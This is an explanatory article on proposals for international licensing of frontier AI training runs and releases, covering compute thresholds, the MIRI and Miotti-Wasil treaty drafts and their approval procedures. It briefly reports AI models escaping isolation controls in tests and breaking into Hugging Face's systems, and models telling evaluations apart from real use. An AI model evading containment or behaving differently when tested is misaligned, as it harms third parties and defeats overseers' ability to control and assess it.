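# International licensing and pre-approval of frontier AI training runs and models

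## What does it mean to license a frontier AI model?

International licensing of frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation that would require a developer to get permission from an international body before training a frontier model, releasing it, or both. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, so which models count changes as the technology advances. Supporters borrow the idea from the regulation of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which companies generally cannot sell or operate until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and given approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave an early detailed account of AI licensing under national law, and the international proposals use the same components.

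### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the model's output is wrong. The whole computation that produces the finished weights is called a training run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, so that it follows instructions, for example, or reasons step by step. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a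 chat window and content filters, and uses it internally or offers it to customers. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and charge customers for access (a closed release), or publish them so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model (an open release).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of them would take 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, about a month. That many chips fill purpose-built halls and draw as much power as a town. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, and that another ten-thousandfold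 increase by 2030 would need the capacity of tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power. Only a handful of companies could attempt such a run, so Belfield thinks regulators could monitor them all.

Compute is also useful to regulators because a developer knows the size of a run in advance but often learns what the model can do only once it exists. Most proposals therefore use compute as a first sign of which runs deserve attention. Belfield concedes that this approach would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites broke the link between capability and giant data centres. That link has already weakened somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cheap "distillation", training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, and finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model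 is used. Large data centres remain a good sign that somebody is building a leading model from scratch, but they are a poorer guide to who is copying or improving one.

### What a licence adds to weaker duties

A licence is permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and can withdraw it. Pre-approval is a narrower term for a decision on a single training run or release before it happens. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for American law modelled on aircraft certification, adds that approval should rest on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

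Suppose a company called Tarn plans to start a large training run on 1 March. The table shows what Tarn would face under a licence and under five other kinds of rule.

| Rule | What Tarn has to do | If the regulator has doubts on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the regulator about the run | Tarn starts anyway |
| Registration | Enter itself and its models on an official list and keep the entry current | Tarn starts, provided the entry is complete |
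| Technical standard | Meet a written specification, for example on protecting weights from theft | Tarn starts; a breach may bring a fine later |
| Audit | Let an outside examiner check its practices and report on them | Tarn starts; a bad report may lead to other action |
| Licence | Apply, supply evidence and wait for an answer | Tarn waits, changes its plan or drops it |
| Ban | Nothing, since there is no permission to apply for | Tarn may not start, whatever evidence it has |

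*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law article, treats licensing and prohibition as "two sides of the same coin" because both start by making the activity unlawful. They do share that starting point, but licensing gives an applicant a way to prove what is required for permission. Even people who want strict rules disagree about how much Tarn would have to prove. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, with Righetti, who looks for tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to stop. If a test were inconclusive, Tarn could proceed under Righetti's rule but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

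Real statutes can fall between the rows of the table. The American drug law of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object, which Congress extended to 180 in 1962. If applications are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed regulator has little more than a notification scheme. The rules also depend on one another, because a licensing body needs standards to judge an application against and will usually want an audit to check that the application is true.

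The word "licence" causes some confusion because in AI it can also mean a contract, under which a model's owner lets others use the model on certain terms and can go to court if they break them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) concerns this kind of licence. The licence attached to a downloadable model is also of this kind and involves no regulator.

### Developer, training run, model or data centre

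A licensing law has to specify what it licenses. One option is to license the developer, as regulators do with banks. A bank satisfies the regulator that it is fit to operate, then does business until the regulator withdraws permission. A licensed AI developer could likewise train five models a year without submitting five applications. The drawback is that the regulator doesn't approve individual models, and a well-run company can still make a dangerous one.

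A licence for the training run covers a single project. Belfield compares it with the approvals regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Licensing the finished model is closer to aircraft certification, since the regulator can test the model itself.

A state could also license the data centre, much as it licenses a nuclear site. Buildings are hard to hide, and Belfield suggests letting only companies that comply with the rules accumulate large concentrations of chips. But the owner of a data centre may rent it to many customers and know little about what they compute. A site licence would then do little to control training unless the operator also had to check that each large customer held its own licence. A government could combine these options, as the more ambitious proposals do.

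### Before training and before release

Licensing proposals require a regulator's approval before training, before deployment, or both. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares this to the licensing of American nuclear reactors, which need a construction permit and a separate operating licence. *Certified Safe* outlines a similar sequence for AI. The firm first applies for permission to train, giving details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop and the security measures it has agreed to. During training, which is monitored, the regulator writes the requirements for legal deployment and the firm plans an experiment to test whether the model meets each one. After training, the firm runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of lawful use. Some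 safety duties continue after release.

Before training, a reviewer has no model to test, only a plan and some forecasts. But refusing approval at this stage is more powerful than refusing it later, because weights that do not exist cannot leak. *Certified Safe* notes that a finished model's weights amount to a single computer file, and that a thief who gets it is in much the same position as a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Conditional approval can also help, by requiring good security before training starts. The main difficulty is predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that overall performance tends to rise smoothly with compute while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how real those jumps are. A reviewer could therefore easily approve a run that turns out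 to be harmful or refuse one that would have been harmless.

Before release, the reviewer can examine the model itself. A refusal can keep the weights off the internet and the product away from the public, and a conditional approval might allow access only through the company's servers. Review at this stage comes too late to prevent a theft that has already happened. Passing it also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results in testing and behaviour in the world, and notes that models have become more likely to tell the two settings apart. Scholefield and colleagues cite the view of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. After release, users also add tools and further training that change what the model can do.

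A larger gap in a release licence is that it does not cover models that are never released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use "internal deployment" for systems that do real work but only within the organisation that made them. Such systems often have fewer safeguards and wider access than the public versions, sometimes including the ability to change code or launch training runs. Product law imposes duties when a product is sold, and by then an internal system may have spent months helping to design its successor. Internal deployment is already routine. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that it used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development, and a reported fourfold average gain in staff productivity from a preview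 version.

According to a technical report OpenAI later published, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity. A release licence would not have applied to that model, but a training licence could have if its conditions covered how the company contains models during testing.

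One remedy would be to require the later approval before a model's first internal use rather than before its release. Kwon and Casper's account suggests that this would be difficult. Companies change their internal systems continuously, so there may be no specific version or launch date to tie an approval decision to, and outsiders may not know that the system exists. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use first among the obstacles to enforcement.

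### The argument over prior permission

*Certified Safe* opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that an American company sold in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. It contained a poison and killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and eventually recovered the remaining 234 gallons. A published model can't be recovered this way, because anyone may have copied it, and the same is true of stolen weights. Running a model also costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could build one. The main reason to require a decision in advance is that harm may come before anyone can react, and the step that made it possible may be impossible to reverse. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, drew that conclusion in his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, arguing that developers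 must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy".

Those who would rather act afterwards reply that the worst of these harms are still predictions, while the harm from delay is certain. FDA reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, so a model held back for that long would be roughly one doubling behind when it came out. In the meantime, people who could have used it for research or medicine would have gone without it. Some faults also show up only in use. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. That paper favours licensing for the highest-risk activities, but it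 warns that rules made too early could be bad and hard to change, and could burden safety research. It also describes licensing as potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

The case for requiring prior permission depends largely on whether the developer can still undo the release. If Tarn keeps its weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model the same afternoon a problem appears, so a regulator that waits for evidence is taking a tolerable risk. Tarn can't do this once it has published the weights or lost them. The case therefore seems strongest for open release and for security during training, and weakest for the gradual release of a closed model. Even a closed model might do lasting damage before anyone switched it off, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give that possibility. The Hugging Face intrusion settled one part of the dispute by showing that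 AI systems can act against a third party in a way their developer had not intended. It is much weaker evidence about the mass-casualty scenarios that the most demanding proposals are meant to address.

As of December 2026, no international body can refuse permission for a training run or a release, although some governments have partial powers to do so domestically. The Security Council meeting at which Bengio spoke was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records the American position at that meeting, where Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance".

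## What licensing schemes have been proposed?

In May 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems. Their short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. For any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Altman had already called for such an agency at a US Senate hearing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*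 (2024).

The post doesn't describe an application procedure. It mentions licences only in a passage on exemptions, where the founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Developers above the threshold would presumably face both licences and audits. The founders expected companies to adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries to impose them next. They also suggested a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. But they did not want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they thought stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

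Three years later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving national governments a more precisely defined power, which would cover the release of models but not their training. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the plan. Outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold, and the state could block or reverse a deployment if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

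### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has proposed a full procedure for approving training runs, with deadlines and votes. MIRI thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, and argues that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds it with present methods. Its proposed treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) the deciding body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ISIA with a Coalition Technical Body that answers to the United States and China. Both versions set the same thresholds, but their rules for approval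 are quite different.

Article IV of the ISIA version requires each state to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the ISIA's approval, and anyone may carry out a smaller run without notifying it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

The draft treaty caps post-training at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP, and the cap also covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. The draft therefore lets people run existing models but limits how much anyone can improve them.

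The main ceiling in the MIRI treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Barring a special exemption, the treaty would forbid frontier models and license only a range of smaller ones.

### One application from filing to decision

Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer, wants to train a model for translating contracts. The run will take 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a month on 500 H100s. Tarn's government, rather than Tarn itself, must report the run to the ISIA, and it files on 1 March.

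The filing must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. ISIA staff must also have supervised access to the training data, with a log of who viewed what and protection against copying. The ISIA can refuse the run if Tarn withholds data, which is the only ground for refusal that *Article IV* spells out. The ISIA can also request any other document. It agrees in advance on a set of small changes that Tarn may make during training, such as adjusting a setting, without filing again. Tarn's government reports each change when Tarn makes it.

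If the ISIA has not replied after 30 days, Tarn is approved and can start on 31 March. The ISIA can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, which it may do any number of times. If the delay is excessive, Tarn's government can appeal to the ISIA's director or to its Executive Council, a group of 15 states that decides most questions by majority. Suppose the ISIA extends the review on 25 March, asks where the contracts came from, and approves the run on 20 April.

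After approving the run, the ISIA may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and later for the finished model. If its staff test a checkpoint in May and find it surprisingly good at spotting flaws in software, they can order Tarn to pause, along with every other run of the same class, until they judge it safe to continue. The draft allows such an order in response to "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but it doesn't define the phrase or set a time limit. It leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written yet.

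The Executive Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, provided the director also considers them safe. An exemption can mean that runs within the licensed band are presumed approved, or it can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under ISIA oversight.

Under the November 2025 version, Tarn could not start its run without explicit approval, however long it waited. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can withhold approval or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an official whitelist. This version also drops the two-thirds vote. The Coalition Technical Body grants exemptions, and any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto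 them. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the requirement that both countries' inspectors approve.

The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* help explain the change. They concede that a central agency requires a good deal of trust between states, and suggest that an arrangement between the two leading powers might require each to give up less autonomy. Each government can rely on its own inspector even if neither would ever rely on a common agency. The burden falls on other countries. A French or Brazilian laboratory would need two foreign governments to approve its work, and would have to show both of them its code. It could easily need that approval, since two dozen H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in less than two weeks, and MIRI itself compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

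### A licensed band below a ceiling

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, preceded MIRI's proposal and also has two thresholds, a Danger Threshold initially set at 10²¹ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold initially set at 10²⁴ FLOP. For training runs between the two, a developer must show that it follows appropriate rules and safeguards, such as information security, outside audits, predictions of dangerous capabilities, and risk assessments that estimate the probability of harm. National governments write and apply these rules. The treaty commits them to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds, and might eventually lift the moratorium.

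States must prohibit both armies and companies from developing, possessing or using models above the upper line. Taken literally, this would outlaw models already in everyday use, since GPT-4 was trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by concentrating on training. Miotti and Wasil also require each state to test its emergency plans and show that it can halt a training run quickly, which matters for any licence with a power to suspend. Their treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two governments could begin without waiting for the rest.

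Some proposals would allow only a single institution to do training runs above the ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues describe three: a Multinational AGI Consortium from Miotti and Wasil, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory from Tolga Bilge, and an international joint lab from Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. Under these proposals, a private company could never get permission for the largest runs, however good its evidence. Scholefield and colleagues do not include such an exemption in their own treaty.

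Miotti and Bilge, with Dave Kasten and James Newport, set out a longer programme in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It begins with measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions that can withstand geopolitical rivalry, and then a scientific effort to make very powerful AI controllable. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, has also written a brief for national governments, in which it proposes turning AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, into independent regulators. These regulators would license frontier developers above certain compute thresholds and scores on tests of general intelligence, supervise them before, during and after development, and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised self-replication.

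Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, puts prohibition first and argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### From notification to approval

Belfield proposes starting with reporting duties that governments had adopted or were considering in 2024, then tightening them over time. At first, a company would only notify its government of a planned frontier run. Later, it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the regulator would have to approve the run before it starts.

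Belfield would expand three other duties in the same way. Companies already had to describe their security, and Belfield would make them meet binding standards that draw on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies running large data centres would have to accept audits of how customers use them, rather than just report that the centres exist. Companies now share the results of their own safety tests, but under the proposal independent testers would examine the model and the regulator would decide whether to allow its release. If the results fell short, the regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so most applicants with problems would be told what to fix before a final refusal.

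Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would grow out of joint testing by the national AI safety institutes. It would then develop common safeguards through the international AI summits, monitor whether countries complied with them, and try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would not handle individual applications. The proposal is close to jurisdictional certification, in which the international body approves a state's regulator and the state licenses its own developers.

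This route is attractive because each step requires little of a government. A frontier run already involves months of planning and internal checks, so sharing a risk assessment adds little work. Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next, as governments close loopholes and try to stop others from free-riding. That expectation looks optimistic, because governments can also reverse even the first step. One of the reporting duties Belfield built on came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

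Even so, MIRI recommends rather similar steps towards its much stricter goal. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. A government that wants mild licensing and one that wants a near-total halt could therefore agree on the first steps.

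### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could begin development without permission. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to let the institutes or other public bodies evaluate their models during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Evaluators would get deeper access than ordinary users, extending at most to the weights and the ability to train the model further. Accredited private firms would separately audit each company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover government and military projects too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China were members.

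The wording leaves open what happens when an audit is inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet a pause follows only if they determine that it does. An inconclusive audit of Tarn's model would leave the institutes unconvinced, but without a finding that the risk is unacceptable. With evaluations as immature as Scholefield and colleagues say they are, this could be the usual result, and a real treaty would have to specify whether it leads to a pause.

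It would also have to settle which country's institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise each other's results, because the most sensitive tests may be possible only in the country where the developer is based. In practice, American testers would evaluate American models, and China would have to trust their results. MIRI's double approval is meant to address this kind of distrust, though it has major drawbacks.

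Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for each country if the other also shows restraint. In their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online journal Just Security in November 2026, they argue that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Both claims matter for licensing because a government that thinks its rival is cheating has little reason to hold its own companies to a permit.

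### What happens when nobody answers

The consequences of silence separate these schemes more sharply than their official aims do.

| Scheme | What needs approval | Who decides | If no answer comes | Is refusal the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, book website | Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | ISIA | Approval after 30 days, unless the ISIA extends the review | Above the band, yes; within it, no |
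| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | The same runs | American and Chinese inspectors, both of whom must agree | The run can't start | Above the band, yes; within it, either government can refuse |
| Miotti and Wasil | Development and use of models between two thresholds | National governments | Depends on national law | Above the upper threshold, yes; below it, no |
| Belfield | Frontier training runs and, later, releases | National regulators, with an international agency monitoring the states | The developer waits | No |
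| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing at the start; development must then pass repeated audits | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing a pause | Development continues | No |

### Refusing everything or approving everything

A serious objection to all of these schemes is that they need somebody to judge models that nobody understands well. A reviewer who can't tell a dangerous run from a harmless one can refuse everything to avoid blame for a disaster, or approve everything to keep companies and governments happy. Under MIRI's 30-day rule, an ISIA with too few staff would approve runs by default, while an overly cautious one could extend its reviews forever without having to give a reason for refusal.

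Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write, "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," and they include regulators in that. They therefore propose that the treaty ban the largest runs outright instead of leaving the decision to a reviewer. They admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology and that theirs would sacrifice real benefits, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower will find that sacrifice absurd, and the details of the procedure can't settle that disagreement.

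Within the licensed band, the whitelist lets inspectors check whether a model's code uses familiar methods at a scale the treaty already treats as tolerable, instead of forecasting what the model will be able to do. This works only while old methods stay roughly as powerful as they were. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what once took 9 × 10²⁴. They would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which makes the treaty far more intrusive than a licence for training runs alone.

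Critics also complain that the treaty provides no way to end the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. One commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong forum post about the agreement, replied to the critics that the treaty creates a body that could change the rules once credible safety cases appeared. That may be true, but the body would have to decide whether a safety case was credible. The treaty postpones that hard judgement, perhaps by decades, on the assumption that people will be better at making it by then.

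Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety, ideally by showing that they understand how their systems reach conclusions. Scholefield and colleagues report that the two concede no company can do this yet, and would settle for risk assessments showing that the danger is below an agreed level. American nuclear regulation sets such a level for reactors, whose chance of core damage should be less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from how pumps, valves and power supplies are known to fail. A language model has no comparable list of parts, so a similar estimate for AI would rest heavily on opinion.

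The milder schemes have a better answer because reviewers can also examine the company. Auditors know how to check whether a company protects its model weights and whether its managers act on warnings, so they can tell careful applicants from careless ones without predicting what their models will do. Strict standards could still exclude every applicant for a time. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator requiring that level would have refused every frontier developer, but each would have known what to fix.

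## Which training runs would need a licence?

Most licensing proposals would apply to any training run above a stated number of FLOP. A developer can estimate the number in advance with a formula that needs only two facts about the plan:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the developer feeds through the model. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

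Tarn, the imaginary developer, now plans a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The run will take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took a similar amount, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only that fraction.

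An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Chips run faster at lower numerical precision, so the MIRI draft uses either the total number of operations or the equivalent in standard 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Tarn therefore couldn't get under a threshold by changing the number format.

Without the developer's records, outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. Epoch AI labels its compute figures as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. A tenfold error in either direction would put Tarn's run anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes most proposed thresholds. A licence with a compute trigger therefore depends on developers reporting their own figures and on someone being able to check them.

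### Where the thresholds lie

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table below adds three laws or attempted laws and two older treaty drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, one by Miotti and Wasil and one by Tolga Bilge. The last column applies each to Tarn's run.

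| Rule or proposal | Duties or licence above | Ban above | Tarn's run, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ (duties only) | None | Covered |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ (reporting only) | None | Not covered |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | 10²⁶ (duties only) | None | Not covered |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | Banned |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Banned |
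| Bilge | 10²³ (joint international laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | Banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Needs a licence |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe MIRI's lower band as monitoring, but runs in it also need approval, so it is in effect a licensing requirement. Above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not need the Commission's approval to train.

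The thresholds of the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because their supporters want to stop different things. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP rules out new frontier models. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have allowed every run whose size is publicly known, since the largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Miotti has supported both approaches, having co-written the 10²⁴ treaty and *A Narrow Path*. Even the higher ceiling leaves little room for growth, because Grok 4 is only one doubling short of it and the compute behind frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

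### Limits on computing speed

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also propose limits on how fast a computer may work. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's limits are ten times as high, at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰.

At *A Narrow Path*'s speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling that both proposals share. At the 10²⁰ FLOP/s allowed under Aguirre's plan, it would take just under four months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Nine months at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s yields about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so under *A Narrow Path* the speed limit would usually stop a developer well before the limit on total compute did. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a normal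 run, so the total would be the effective limit, and the largest practical run would be roughly four times as large as under *A Narrow Path*.

A speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run and stop it. It could also restrain very heavy use of a finished model, which a limit on training cannot do. But the industry has already built far past both ceilings. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at full speed, 150 times the lower ceiling. If it ran as a single machine, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. Its owner would have to divide it into separate parts or switch most of it off, depending on how the rule was worded. By contrast, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is only about 100 H100s, which fit inside a 12-metre container, so a licensing body would find it much harder to find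 out who needed a licence.

### How many models a threshold covers

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Adding Grok 4 brings the total above 10²⁶ to three models from two companies. The true count in late 2026 must be higher, but many developers don't publish enough information to determine it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

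Forecasts from 2025 suggest how quickly a licensing body's workload could grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies kept up with the leader. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10²⁵.

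Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run so far, which would cover only 14 to 16 models a year. A licensing body could plan its staffing around that number, but models would leave its scope when someone else trained a larger one, even though they were no safer than before.

These forecasts count a base model and all its later versions as one. Epoch treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the developer made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that required a new licence for every substantial update would face many more applications. If it required no new licence for updates, Tarn could get a licence for a harmless base model and add the worrying abilities afterwards. To address this, *A Narrow Path* proposes a separate licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, whatever compute they take, but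 somebody would have to decide which modifications meet that test.

### The dispute over compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for basing the threshold on training compute. The figure is known before training, and a cloud provider can help check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. The measure also discourages evasion, since a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

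They called compute a crude proxy for danger and wanted regulators to use it as a first filter, to find the models that deserved a closer look. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needed. This argument supports a licensing band much better than a ban. Under *A Narrow Path*, Tarn would get a review above 10²⁵ FLOP and might pass it. Under the MIRI draft, it would be banned above 10²⁴ FLOP without a review. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a limit on capabilities, and they treat compute as the available substitute.

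Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024. In her view, scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, are a weak basis for judging the risk of future models because they describe past ones and aren't laws of nature. She also warned that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what thresholds do in practice, which is mostly to trigger scrutiny.

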